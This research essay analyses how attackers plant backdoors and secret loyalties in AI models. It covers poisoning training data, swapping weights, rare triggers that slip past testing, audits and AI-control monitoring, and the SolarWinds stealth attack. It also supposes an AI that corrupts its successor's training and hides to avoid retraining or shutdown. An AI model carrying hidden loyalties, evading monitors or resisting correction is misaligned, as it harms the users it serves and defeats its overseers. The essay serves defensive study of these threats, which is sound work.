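# How attackers' need for stealth affects the detection of backdoored AI models

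## Backdoored models and advanced persistent threats

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, deliberately planted in software or an AI model, that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Its trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. Backdoors in ordinary software are decades old, but backdoors in AI models are a newer worry. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that states are the attackers most likely to try planting one. States already run highly skilled, patient hacking groups, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats, or APTs. These groups depend on concealment, and they know that using their access less makes it harder to discover but also less useful. Anyone who plants a backdoor in a model must also choose between using it more and keeping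 it hidden.

An attacker could tamper with a coding assistant so that it writes sound code for everyone except one company, whose programs come out slightly easier to break into. The company's name is the trigger and the weakened code is the payload. A tester could request ten thousand programs without mentioning the company and see nothing wrong. Even a tester who did mention it might not notice the weakened code, because ordinary code has flaws too. Banerjee and Aarne open with a similar fictional case, set in 2028, in which a coding agent adds subtle bugs only where it detects signs of American software. It adds few enough that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code.

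In conventional software, a programmer wrote the malicious instruction, and another programmer can in principle find it and read it. A language model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read those the way they read source code. The company in the example was not careless, since it bought the product from a supplier it trusted. An attack that reaches its victims through a trusted product or supplier is called a supply-chain attack. AI models are attractive for such attacks because a handful of them serve so many customers.

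### Three ways into a model

Developers build a large model in stages, and the stages differ in who can reach them.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from public websites and code repositories. An attacker who wants to poison this data, meaning to slip harmful examples into it, needs only the ability to publish, not access to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that were later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Attackers also don't need much text. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). But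 nobody outside the developer can be sure that a given page will survive filtering, enter the training set or have the intended effect.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, using much smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings. Most of this data is private, so the attacker generally has to be an insider or gain an insider's access. However, some developers also train on ratings from users, and anyone can be a user. Inside access adds risk, but it lets the attacker study the developer's filters and choose data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet private data less strictly than web data.

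An attacker can also leave the training alone and replace the finished model. The model's weights are a set of files, and anyone able to change those files, where the developer stores them or runs the model, could substitute the weights of a different model. The research group Forethought argued in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that this is probably the easiest way to produce a secretly disloyal model at any company that does not reliably prevent it, and suspected that the leading companies did not. A well-understood remedy is to record a checksum of the approved weights, which is a short fingerprint computed from the files, and compare it with the checksum of the weights in use. A match shows only that the weights are the ones the developer approved, so a model that learned its backdoor from poisoned data would still pass.

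### How APTs operate

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded hacking group, usually tied to a state, that seeks long-lasting secret access to chosen targets. *Advanced persistent threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that such a group pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. The entry also lists gaining a position to do harm later as one of the group's possible aims, so an operation can succeed without any visible effect.

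Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that responds to break-ins, divides a typical intrusion into eight stages in its *Targeted attack life cycle*. The attacker studies the target, breaks into a first machine, establishes a foothold there, gains higher privileges, explores the network, moves to other machines, secures continued access, and finally carries out its mission.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, shows how those stages look in practice and how long the last one can be delayed. American and allied agencies described its operations in February 2024 in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The group first learns a target network's layout, who runs it and how its users normally behave. It typically gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such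 as a router or firewall, then obtains an administrator's credentials and uses them to reach the server that manages the network's accounts. From there it copies the database of scrambled passwords, which it probably cracks elsewhere.

After that, the group does very little except return to check that its access still works and to collect fresh passwords. It probably took the database from three such servers at one victim over four years. CISA and its partners saw signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services such as energy and water in a crisis, largely because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary spying.

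Volt Typhoon rarely installs malicious software once inside a network. It uses the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, a practice known as living off the land, and selectively deletes logs. In some cases the operators may even have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, when a login would have looked odd. A standard defence is to search for indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of an attacker, such as a file hash or server address, that other organisations can also search for. This is less effective against Volt Typhoon because an intruder who logs in with a real password and runs the system's own programs leaves few such traces.

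Ordinary cybercriminals want money, usually soon. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, must reveal themselves to collect. In 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, compared with 14% of all the firm's cases. Criminals have also become faster. One gang often breaks in and passes the access to another, and Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time for that hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

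The contrast is clearest in dwell time, the time between a compromise and its discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment where security software seldom runs. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone notices such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. These figures probably understate dwell time, since they cover only intrusions that somebody found.

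### Where a defender can look

Someone who suspects a backdoor in a model can examine the training data and its records, the finished model, or the model in use.

Work on the data depends on provenance, a reliable record of where a program, a dataset or a set of model weights came from and what was done to it. For web pages Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the source address and the date. For text that another model generated they want the name of that model, and for all data a log of every change. Developers can also filter out suspicious documents before training, but the numbers are against them. Banerjee and Aarne work through the case of a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and a training set of 100 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

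- The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues come to about 287,000 tokens.
- A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets through one part in a thousand, so an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to survive.
- That is still only 0.00029% of the training set.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would suffice for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest in the experiment, which is a big extrapolation. It also leaves out the filter's false positive rate, the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. At a rate of just 1%, the developer would throw away a trillion tokens of good data. Banerjee and Aarne also warn of published attacks whose poisoned samples get past a judge that knows exactly how the attack works.

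A black-box audit of the finished model uses only its inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights or internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. With black-box access to the coding assistant, an auditor has to guess the company's name, or something close to it, to see the weakened code. An auditor with white-box access has at least a chance of finding traces of the backdoor without guessing the name.

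Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to uncover a backdoor. They rate white-box methods higher but concede that thoroughly examining the largest models is expensive and that an attacker may design a backdoor to evade it. Forethought was more optimistic about black-box audits in January 2026, judging that they could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But by May, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had trained small models whose secret loyalties these audits mostly missed (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). Customers who use a model over the internet cannot run white-box audits themselves because they do not have its weights, so they depend on the developer or on an auditor to whom the developer gives access.

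When an attacker activates a backdoor in a deployed model, the model receives the actual trigger, which no test is guaranteed to include. Banerjee and Aarne group the methods for this stage under the name AI control. These methods assume that the model may be compromised. The operator logs what the model does, monitors its outputs and written reasoning, confines it to narrow tasks, or runs it in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But the trigger also sets off the payload, which a monitor has to pick out from a large volume of ordinary work. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% that reads a million harmless programs will raise a thousand false alarms.

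None of these inspections replaces the others. An audit does little good if someone can swap the weights afterwards. Forethought expects that audits and protection against swaps will eventually be insufficient unless companies also keep a record of all their training data that nobody can secretly alter.

### Fixed triggers and secret loyalties

The attacker who tampered with the coding assistant chose both the trigger and the payload in advance, but a subtler attacker might choose neither. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, stress that operators, auditors and users do not know about the loyalty, unlike a preference that a company states openly in its published rules for a model. According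 to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the attacker specifies a behaviour for a standard backdoor but a goal for a secret loyalty, and the model works out for itself which actions serve that goal.

Kwon and colleagues classify these cases along two axes, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes briefly. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to the model continuously assessing whether the moment is right. Action-space breadth ranges from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best in the circumstances.

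The coding assistant is narrow in both activation and range of actions, since it only weakens code, and only when the company's name appears. Suppose the attacker is a rival firm. If only the range of actions widens, the company's name still triggers the behaviour, but the model chooses how to help the rival, perhaps by adding a security flaw to one project and giving bad advice in the next. If only the activation widens, the model looks for an opening in every task but can still only weaken code. If both are as wide as possible, the model looks for chances to help the rival in everything it works on and chooses how to do so.

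Lamerton and Roger's models have a trigger that is broader than a fixed word but much narrower than constant watchfulness. The models' principal is a politician, and they encourage a user towards extreme and harmful acts when the conversation shows that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would benefit that politician. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors, "narrow" loyalties and full loyalties on a single scale. Separate axes for trigger and payload are more useful, because they leave room for a loyalty that needs a password to activate it and then acts with complete freedom. In that case a defender must search for an unknown trigger, as with a simple backdoor, but the payload is far less predictable. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that need no trigger at all.

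A case's position on the axes affects what a defender can search for. Almost any string of characters could be a trigger, but the list of people and organisations able to corrupt a leading model is fairly short. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, plus another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority if one counts every technical insider. These numbers are one author's rough guess. Testing for loyalty to even one principal also requires comparing the model's behaviour across many situations, whereas checking a suspected trigger takes a single query.

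People disagree about how soon anyone could build the broadest kind. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that it should take little training, because a language model already knows who the likely principals are and what they want. The essay's author agreed that models have this knowledge but doubted that it is enough, since instilling a lasting disposition to pursue someone's interests may take much more poisoned data than linking a trigger to a behaviour. How much more data it would take is an open empirical question.

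## Why attackers accept fewer victims in exchange for staying hidden

Every additional victim raises the chance that someone will notice the attack. Suppose each victim of a hidden attack has a 1% chance of spotting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 10% with ten victims, 63% with a hundred, and 95% with three hundred. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, makes the same point about hacking in general, that an operation is more likely to be discovered by a victim the more systems it affects. An operation usually fails once it is discovered, because the victim can delete the malicious software and repair the flaw that let it in. If the victims all use the same backdoored AI model, one customer who notices the attack could end it for everyone.

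An attacker therefore has to decide when to use a backdoor and against whom.

### Choosing the moment

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) treats the choice of when to attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker holds a "resource", which is any means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, such as a recruited insider or a zero-day exploit, which uses a previously unknown software flaw. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees the current stakes, *s*, meaning how much there is to gain by using the resource now. For later periods, the attacker knows only how likely each level of stakes is.

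A resource's stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker uses it now. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of stealth, since even a loud attack has high stealth if the victim cannot fix the weakness. Persistence, *P*, is the same probability if the attacker leaves the resource alone. The model also has a discount factor, *w*, typically about 0.9, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. *V* is the value of holding a working resource at the start of a period, before the attacker knows that period's stakes.

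An attacker who uses the resource now gets *s* at once and keeps a future worth *wSV*. An attacker who waits gets nothing now and keeps a future worth *wPV*. Using it is better when *s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, which rearranges to

*s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*)

Axelrod and Iliev do not print this inequality, but it follows directly from their definitions. The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker expects to lose by acting now. It depends on *V*, which in turn depends on how the attacker behaves. If the attacker acts whenever the stakes reach some threshold, *q* is the probability that they reach it in a given period, and *G* is the average gain when they do, then

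*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

For example, suppose *w* is 0.9, *S* is 0.3, *P* is 0.8, and stakes of 1 and 10 are equally likely. An attacker does better by saving the resource for stakes of 10, which gives *V* = 5 / 0.505, or 9.90, than by using it in every period, which gives *V* = 5.5 / 0.73, or 7.53. The rule sets the threshold for using the resource at 0.9 × 9.90 × 0.5, or 4.46, well above stakes of 1.

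If *P* is 0.4, saving the resource for stakes of 10 is worth 7.30. Using it in every period is still worth 7.53, since persistence makes no difference to an attacker who never waits. The threshold for using it drops to 0.68, so the attacker acts even when the stakes are 1. Saving the resource becomes the better choice when persistence rises above about 0.45.

Axelrod and Iliev get similar results when a die roll sets the stakes. With *S* at half of *P*, the attacker should act on any roll when *P* is 0.1 but wait for at least a 4 when *P* is 1. More stealth lowers this threshold, because an attacker who expects to keep the resource after using it has less reason to save it. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. If the payoffs double with each face of the die, from 1 up to 32, then at *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4 the attacker should wait for at least a 4, compared with a 3 on the ordinary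 die. If the stakes never change, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev think this describes criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, and perhaps terrorists who want to cause harm.

Stealth (*S*) and persistence (*P*) are hard to estimate. As one benchmark for persistence, Axelrod and Iliev note that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. A resource built on one of those flaws would have had a *P* close to 1. For stealth, they cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. These figures are more than a decade old, and both probabilities depend on how vigilant the target is.

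The model works better as advice than as a description of what states do. In September 2010 China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth mineral exports, abruptly halted them while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early, since its hold over the market would probably have lasted for years. They also have some trouble explaining routine Chinese cyber espionage, which victims often detect and which goes on when little is at stake. They suggest that China may have expected its resources to expire soon, or to go unnoticed by at least some targets. Either is possible, but because *S* and *P* are estimated after the event, the model can fit almost any behaviour.

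Their more robust warning to defenders is that a quiet period is weak evidence of how vulnerable an organisation is, because a capable attacker may be waiting for something worth the risk.

### Models that developers keep replacing

Axelrod and Iliev argue that a busy market in zero-day exploits lowers persistence, the chance that an exploit saved today will still work later. When more people look for flaws, someone else is more likely to find the one an attacker is saving, so the attacker should use it sooner and for lower stakes. Frequent retraining could also lower the persistence of backdoors in AI models, since a new version may lack the backdoor even if nobody noticed it. The attacker would then have less reason to wait. This claim about AI backdoors is an inference from a general mathematical model of cyber conflict, not from observed attacks.

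The inference is also weaker than the example above suggests, because the example lowered only *P*. Replacing a model removes a backdoor whether or not the attacker has used it, so *S* should fall in the same proportion. The table keeps the other numbers and adds two cases in which both *P* and *S* fall.

| Persistence (*P*) | Stealth (*S*) | *V* if used every period | *V* if saved for stakes of 10 | Bar for acting | Acts for stakes of 1? |
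|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 7.53 | 9.90 | 4.46 | No |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 7.53 | 7.30 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 6.36 | 6.65 | 1.50 | No |
| 0.27 | 0.10 | 6.04 | 5.99 | 0.91 | Yes |

Halving both probabilities lowers the threshold for acting from 4.46 to 1.50, but the attacker still waits for 10. Acting for 1 is worthwhile only when the backdoor's chance of surviving each replacement falls to roughly one in three. Frequent retraining therefore makes attackers less willing to wait, but the effect may be smaller than defenders would hope.

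A backdoor may also outlive the model that carries it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty on to its successor if the developer trains the successor on text the compromised model wrote. Poisoned web pages can also stay online and enter the next training set. If an attacker can count on either route, persistence could be much higher than a single model's lifespan implies. Even where retraining does make attackers impatient, the defender sees more activity but also suffers the harm sooner.

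### Choosing the victims

Axelrod and Iliev's formula models an attacker with a single target, but it can also compare attacks of different sizes. If the attacker uses the resource in every period, the formula reduces to *V* = *G* / (1 − *wS*). As in the earlier example, each victim has a 1% chance of noticing in a given year, and we assume that one discovery ends the operation everywhere.

Suppose there are a hundred possible victims, each worth 1 a year to the attacker. Attacking all of them has a value of about 149, while attacking only one has a value of about 9. The attacker does better by attacking everyone, even though the mass attack has only a 37% chance of surviving its first year. Now suppose that one victim is worth 100 a year and the others are still worth 1. Attacking everyone has a value of about 297, while attacking only the valuable target has a value of about 917, so the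 attacker gets about three times as much by leaving the other 99 alone.

Real victims differ in vigilance as well as value, and they warn each other. But the calculation shows the basic condition for restraint to benefit an attacker, which is that most of the value lies in a few targets. To a criminal gang, one company's ransom is much like another's, but an intelligence service may want one particular ministry, and thousands of other victims would add little except risk.

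### What a rare trigger does to testing

A narrow choice of victims also helps a backdoored model get through testing before its release. Suppose that the trigger appears in one input out of every million, and that testers draw their inputs at random from the same kind of traffic the model will meet in use. The probability that *n* tests include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*

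If a backdoor's trigger appears in about one in a million inputs, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of including it at least once. Testers need about three million tests to raise that chance to 95%. A developer could run 100,000 tests, very probably see no attack, and release a model that attacks about 1,000 times over a billion customer uses.

A trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find and gives the attacker a tenth as many opportunities. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, testers would need about three billion tests to find it, but the backdoor would activate about once in a billion uses.

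These figures assume that a tester who hits the trigger recognises the payload. If the payload is a subtle programming flaw that testers notice only one time in ten, they need thirty million tests for a 95% chance of catching it. A broad political slant is easy to catch. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of tampering because an evaluator can keep asking about sensitive topics. If the slant shows in one answer out of ten, an evaluator who asks 29 questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one slanted answer.

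Attackers can also design a trigger that testers are unlikely to encounter. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case of the coding agent, the attackers worry that signs of American software are so common that they might trigger the backdoor in the developer's own tests. They could require a second condition, such as the name of a particular company. If two independent conditions each hold in one in a thousand inputs, both hold in one in a million.

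Attackers could instead use a secret passphrase and have an insider at the target put it into the company's files. A passphrase largely avoids the trade-off between rarity and usefulness, since it almost never occurs by chance but appears wherever the attacker puts it. However, the attacker then needs an insider at every target, and avoiding that kind of effort was much of the reason for corrupting a shared model.

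### Motive and dwell time

If this reasoning is right, attackers who profit from long access should stay hidden longer than those who want a quick payment. Mandiant's median dwell times for 2025 were 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, which is broadly consistent with this. The gap between espionage and other intrusions is probably larger, because the overall figure includes the espionage cases.

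The median was also 122 days in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers are largely after wages, so wanting money does not by itself make an intruder hasty. They keep getting paid for as long as they go unnoticed, whereas a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to collect a ransom.

Ransomware groups have to announce themselves to get paid, and they also try to make recovery impossible without payment. Kutscher reports that groups in 2025 were deleting backups and attacking the systems that manage user accounts. The groups announce themselves last, and victims sometimes learn of the intrusion before then. In 41% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim's own staff found the intrusion first, and in another 15% an outside party told the victim.

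This makes dwell time an awkward measure of how detectable an attacker is. If a gang locks a company's files on the fifth day, the dwell time is at most five days, however well the gang hid before then. The figures are good evidence that motive affects how long attackers try to stay hidden, but weaker evidence that spies are harder to find on any given day. Where spies do hide better, skill and money may explain it as well as motive. According to SecurityWeek, the median dwell time across all of Mandiant's cases fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, but this may be because defenders became faster or because more attackers now announce themselves.

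Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group that CISA found in American infrastructure, is close to Axelrod and Iliev's ideal of a patient attacker. Cutting off a city's water would reveal the intrusion and prompt every other utility to look for the same thing, so stealth, in their model, is low. The group's access may have lasted five years, which suggests high persistence. American authorities believe the group wants to slow a military mobilisation, so the stakes are also concentrated in a rare event.

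Sources disagree about how much of this access remains. An official of the US National Security Agency said that the group had not succeeded in persisting in critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, disagrees. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he says the group is still very active and predicts that some of the compromised sites will never be found. He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but that many water utilities will probably never be able to. China denies any involvement. Neither Dragos nor the agency can know how many intrusions remain undiscovered, and both have an interest in their own account, since Dragos sells protection against such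 groups and the agency has successes to report.

Attackers who use BRICKSTORM, the backdoor with an average dwell time of 393 days, benefit for as long as they keep their access. According to Kutscher, it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up on network appliances. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with American and Canadian partners, attributes the malware's use to Chinese state groups and publishes indicators of compromise. Other victims can use these indicators to find the malware on their own systems. One discovery can therefore expose attacks elsewhere, so attackers have a reason not to use the same tool everywhere.

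### Speed, intensity and control

Secrecy limits what an operation can achieve as well as when the attacker can use it. Maschmeyer's trilemma concerns three things that an attacker would like to have at once:

- Speed is how quickly an operation goes from its start to its effect.
- Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's command over the target system and over the effects produced through it.

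Maschmeyer argues that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, and so makes mistakes or settles for a weaker effect. Reaching more systems, or more sensitive ones, raises the risk of discovery and unintended damage. An attacker can reduce these risks by preparing for longer, which slows the operation, or by attacking fewer systems, which makes it less intense. Operations that are both intense and well controlled are too slow to be of much use in a crisis, and the long preparation gives the victim more time to discover them.

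Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, and describes two of them in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*. In 2016, hackers attacked the power grid with a program that could physically damage equipment. They had overlooked that the industrial control systems reversed network addresses, so the destructive commands never reached their targets, and the Ukrainians restored power in little more than an hour. The NotPetya malware of 2017 had a far greater effect and reduced Ukraine's GDP. But it also spread much further than its makers apparently intended, disrupted businesses across much of the world and led to Western sanctions on Russia.

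Both cases fit the theory, though five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same group. The cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he judged such operations to be of limited use, and wanted to add secrecy as a fourth constraint. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that secrecy is a precondition. He argued that an operation has to stay hidden until it takes effect, and that the work of hiding it limits the other three.

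The theory covers operations that disrupt or manipulate something, not espionage, but Maschmeyer's reply includes an espionage case that Axelrod and Iliev's rule explains well. Hackers probably linked to the Chinese government were using unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, to spy on a few victims. The security firm Volexity detected them and published details of the flaws. The hackers then used further unknown flaws to target a much broader group of victims. Once exposure had made a repair likely, they had much less to gain from saving the original flaws for later or limiting the number of victims.

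Someone planning to poison an AI model will probably find control the hardest of the three to obtain. One model can reach many customers, but an outsider who poisons public data cannot be sure of the result. An insider has more control but also more to lose.

### What each attacker stands to lose

An exposed attacker can lose more than the backdoor. Axelrod and Iliev subtract such losses from the gain from using a resource. If each use carries an expected penalty *L*, the attacker acts only when *s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*) + *L*. Without a penalty, the attacker in the second row of the table acts for stakes of 1, but a penalty of only 0.5 makes waiting for stakes of 10 the better choice.

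Banerjee and Aarne write that a state that tampers with a model risks diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation. These penalties are real, but states can evidently bear them, since they keep spying despite often being caught. They may care more about losing access that took years to build, or about wasting one of their limited stock of zero-day exploits.

Insiders personally face criminal prosecution and civil claims, which is partly why Banerjee and Aarne rate them as only moderately likely to attack. Senior executives may have less to fear than other staff because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. The law is also somewhat uncertain. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model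 using access the company granted.

Banerjee and Aarne also consider an AI system that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. A developer who discovered this could retrain the system or shut it down, so the system would have a strong reason to hide. They think current models probably lack the ability to do this.

Terrorist groups risk military retaliation or prosecution, but some may still accept exposure. A group that wants to cause public damage may consider one visible success worth losing the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne expect such groups to rely on crude poisoning of public data, which is relatively easy to detect.

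Ordinary criminals have little reason to hide for long. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that they will attack models at all, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. One exception would be a criminal who biased a model's investment advice and bought the favoured shares beforehand. That scheme would depend on secrecy, but Banerjee and Aarne think it is too unpredictable to be attractive.

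A state that wants its retaliation to be seen has little reason to hide either. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 hit 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste, and Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. Even an attacker like this needs secrecy until the attack. A backdoor meant to cause one spectacular failure still has to get past the developer's tests.

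## Poisoned software updates that spared most recipients: SolarWinds, ASUS and Notepad++

In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, but the hackers went on to exploit only about a hundred of them. The US government identified the hackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Russia denies involvement.

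### Tampering with the build

The hackers were inside SolarWinds' network by about January 2019. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes at least nine months of surveillance before the hackers changed anything in the product. In autumn 2019 they added harmless code to Orion to test whether it would reach customers. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that this code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor. The hackers then waited about five months before returning with the real backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST.

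Programmers write software as readable source code, and an automated process called the build turns it into the program that customers run. The hackers left the company's stored source code alone and interfered only with the build, using a tool that CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes in detail:

1. Every second, the tool checked whether the build software was running and whether it was building Orion.
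2. If so, the tool computed the fingerprint of one particular source file, to confirm that it was the version the hackers expected.
3. It backed up that file and put a copy containing SUNBURST in its place.
4. The build software turned the altered file into part of Orion.
5. When the build finished, the tool put the original file back.

The hackers put much of their effort into not breaking anything, because a failed build would have made SolarWinds' developers investigate. They switched off compiler warnings around their own lines of code. They also added a signal that made the tool finish its current work before exiting, since stopping it halfway could have left the source code broken.

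A programmer who reviewed every line of Orion's stored source code would therefore have found nothing. SolarWinds digitally signed the altered file on 24 March 2020, as it would any other release. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. This file's signature was valid because the hackers had changed the file before SolarWinds signed it.

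### Waiting, checking and choosing

According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first published technical account of the backdoor, SUNBURST did nothing for a randomly chosen 12 to 14 days after installation. Anyone who tested the update for a week would have seen normal behaviour. A customer who later noticed odd network traffic would have had little reason to blame an update installed two weeks earlier.

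After the delay, SUNBURST checked that it was running inside the real Orion program, on a computer that belonged to an organisation's network. It also looked for a long list of analysis tools and security products. If an analysis tool was running, SUNBURST stopped and tried again later. It disabled some of the security products. These checks made it less likely to act on a machine where an expert was watching.

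SUNBURST then made up an internet name and looked it up in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that converts names into the numeric addresses computers use. The name contained an encoded version of the victim's own network name, so the hackers learned from an ordinary lookup whose computer SUNBURST was on. Some replies made SUNBURST shut down permanently. Another kind directed it to a second server, from which the hackers could send commands.

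On most infected computers, the attack stopped at the lookups. Microsoft, which searched data from its security products, estimated that the hackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for them, and started working inside the chosen networks in May. In June they removed their malicious code from SolarWinds' build system, although nobody had discovered it. Microsoft suggested that they had enough interesting targets by then.

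The hackers installed a second program inside each chosen network and took care to hide its connection to Orion. SUNBURST changed a Windows setting so that the next time a certain routine system process ran, the computer would also start the hackers' script. The script loaded the second program and then reversed the change. An investigator who found the second program would trace it back to an ordinary part of Windows. Microsoft thought the hackers considered the Orion backdoor too valuable to lose if a victim discovered the second program.

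They also gave the second program a different file name, folder, timestamps and server address on every machine. A victim who found one copy therefore could not easily use it to find the others, or to help another victim search. Microsoft called this an incredible effort that other attackers do not normally make.

### About a hundred out of 18,000

The estimates of how many organisations the hackers exploited count slightly different things:

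| Count | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who downloaded an affected update | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Microsoft customers the hackers exploited | About 60 | Microsoft |
| Organisations the hackers targeted | About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies | US government |

The government's figures, reported by SecurityWeek, come to about 0.6% of the downloads. The 18,000 includes customers who never installed the update and others whose Orion server had no internet connection. SolarWinds based its own estimate on a sample of DNS records and had an interest in a low number. The government's count may also include organisations that the hackers entered by another route. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes some victims whose passwords the hackers had guessed. Even the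 early reports of more than 250 victims would imply only about 1.4% of downloads.

Stealth may not be the only reason for such a low figure. Skilled people had to work by hand inside each chosen network, and no intelligence service has enough of them to do this in 18,000. A shortage of staff would explain why the hackers ignored most recipients, but not why they built in a command to shut the backdoor down permanently or removed the backdoor from new builds in June. Those choices saved little labour but left fewer places where someone might find the backdoor.

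In February 2021, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate Intelligence Committee he believed that the group behind the SolarWinds attack was "more concerned about operational security than mission accomplished" (*Open Hearing*, 2022). Senators at the hearing wanted to know how everyone else had missed the attack.

### An unfamiliar phone

FireEye was one of the hundred or so victims. In autumn 2020, a member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered for access to the company's network. The team called the employee, who had registered only one of them. Someone else had added the second to log in as the employee.

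FireEye put almost 100 people on the investigation. They found that the intruder had stolen the tools FireEye uses to test its clients' defences, but could not tell how the intruder had got in. They exhausted every other lead, and the earliest trace they had of the break-in was on a server running Orion. The update on that server contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. FireEye's staff decompiled the programs into more than a million lines of readable code and found the backdoor. Mandia told the senators that an update from a trusted supplier was the last place anyone would look.

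FireEye discovered the backdoor because the hackers, after using it, made the small mistake of registering a phone. The company also had unusually skilled investigators and a strong reason to keep investigating. Two other security firms had come close to discovering the backdoor. In July 2020, Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what might have been a bad Orion update. It removed the intruder but decided it had too little evidence to tell SolarWinds. About three months later, Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It investigated with SolarWinds, but neither company recognised a supply-chain attack, and they closed the case.

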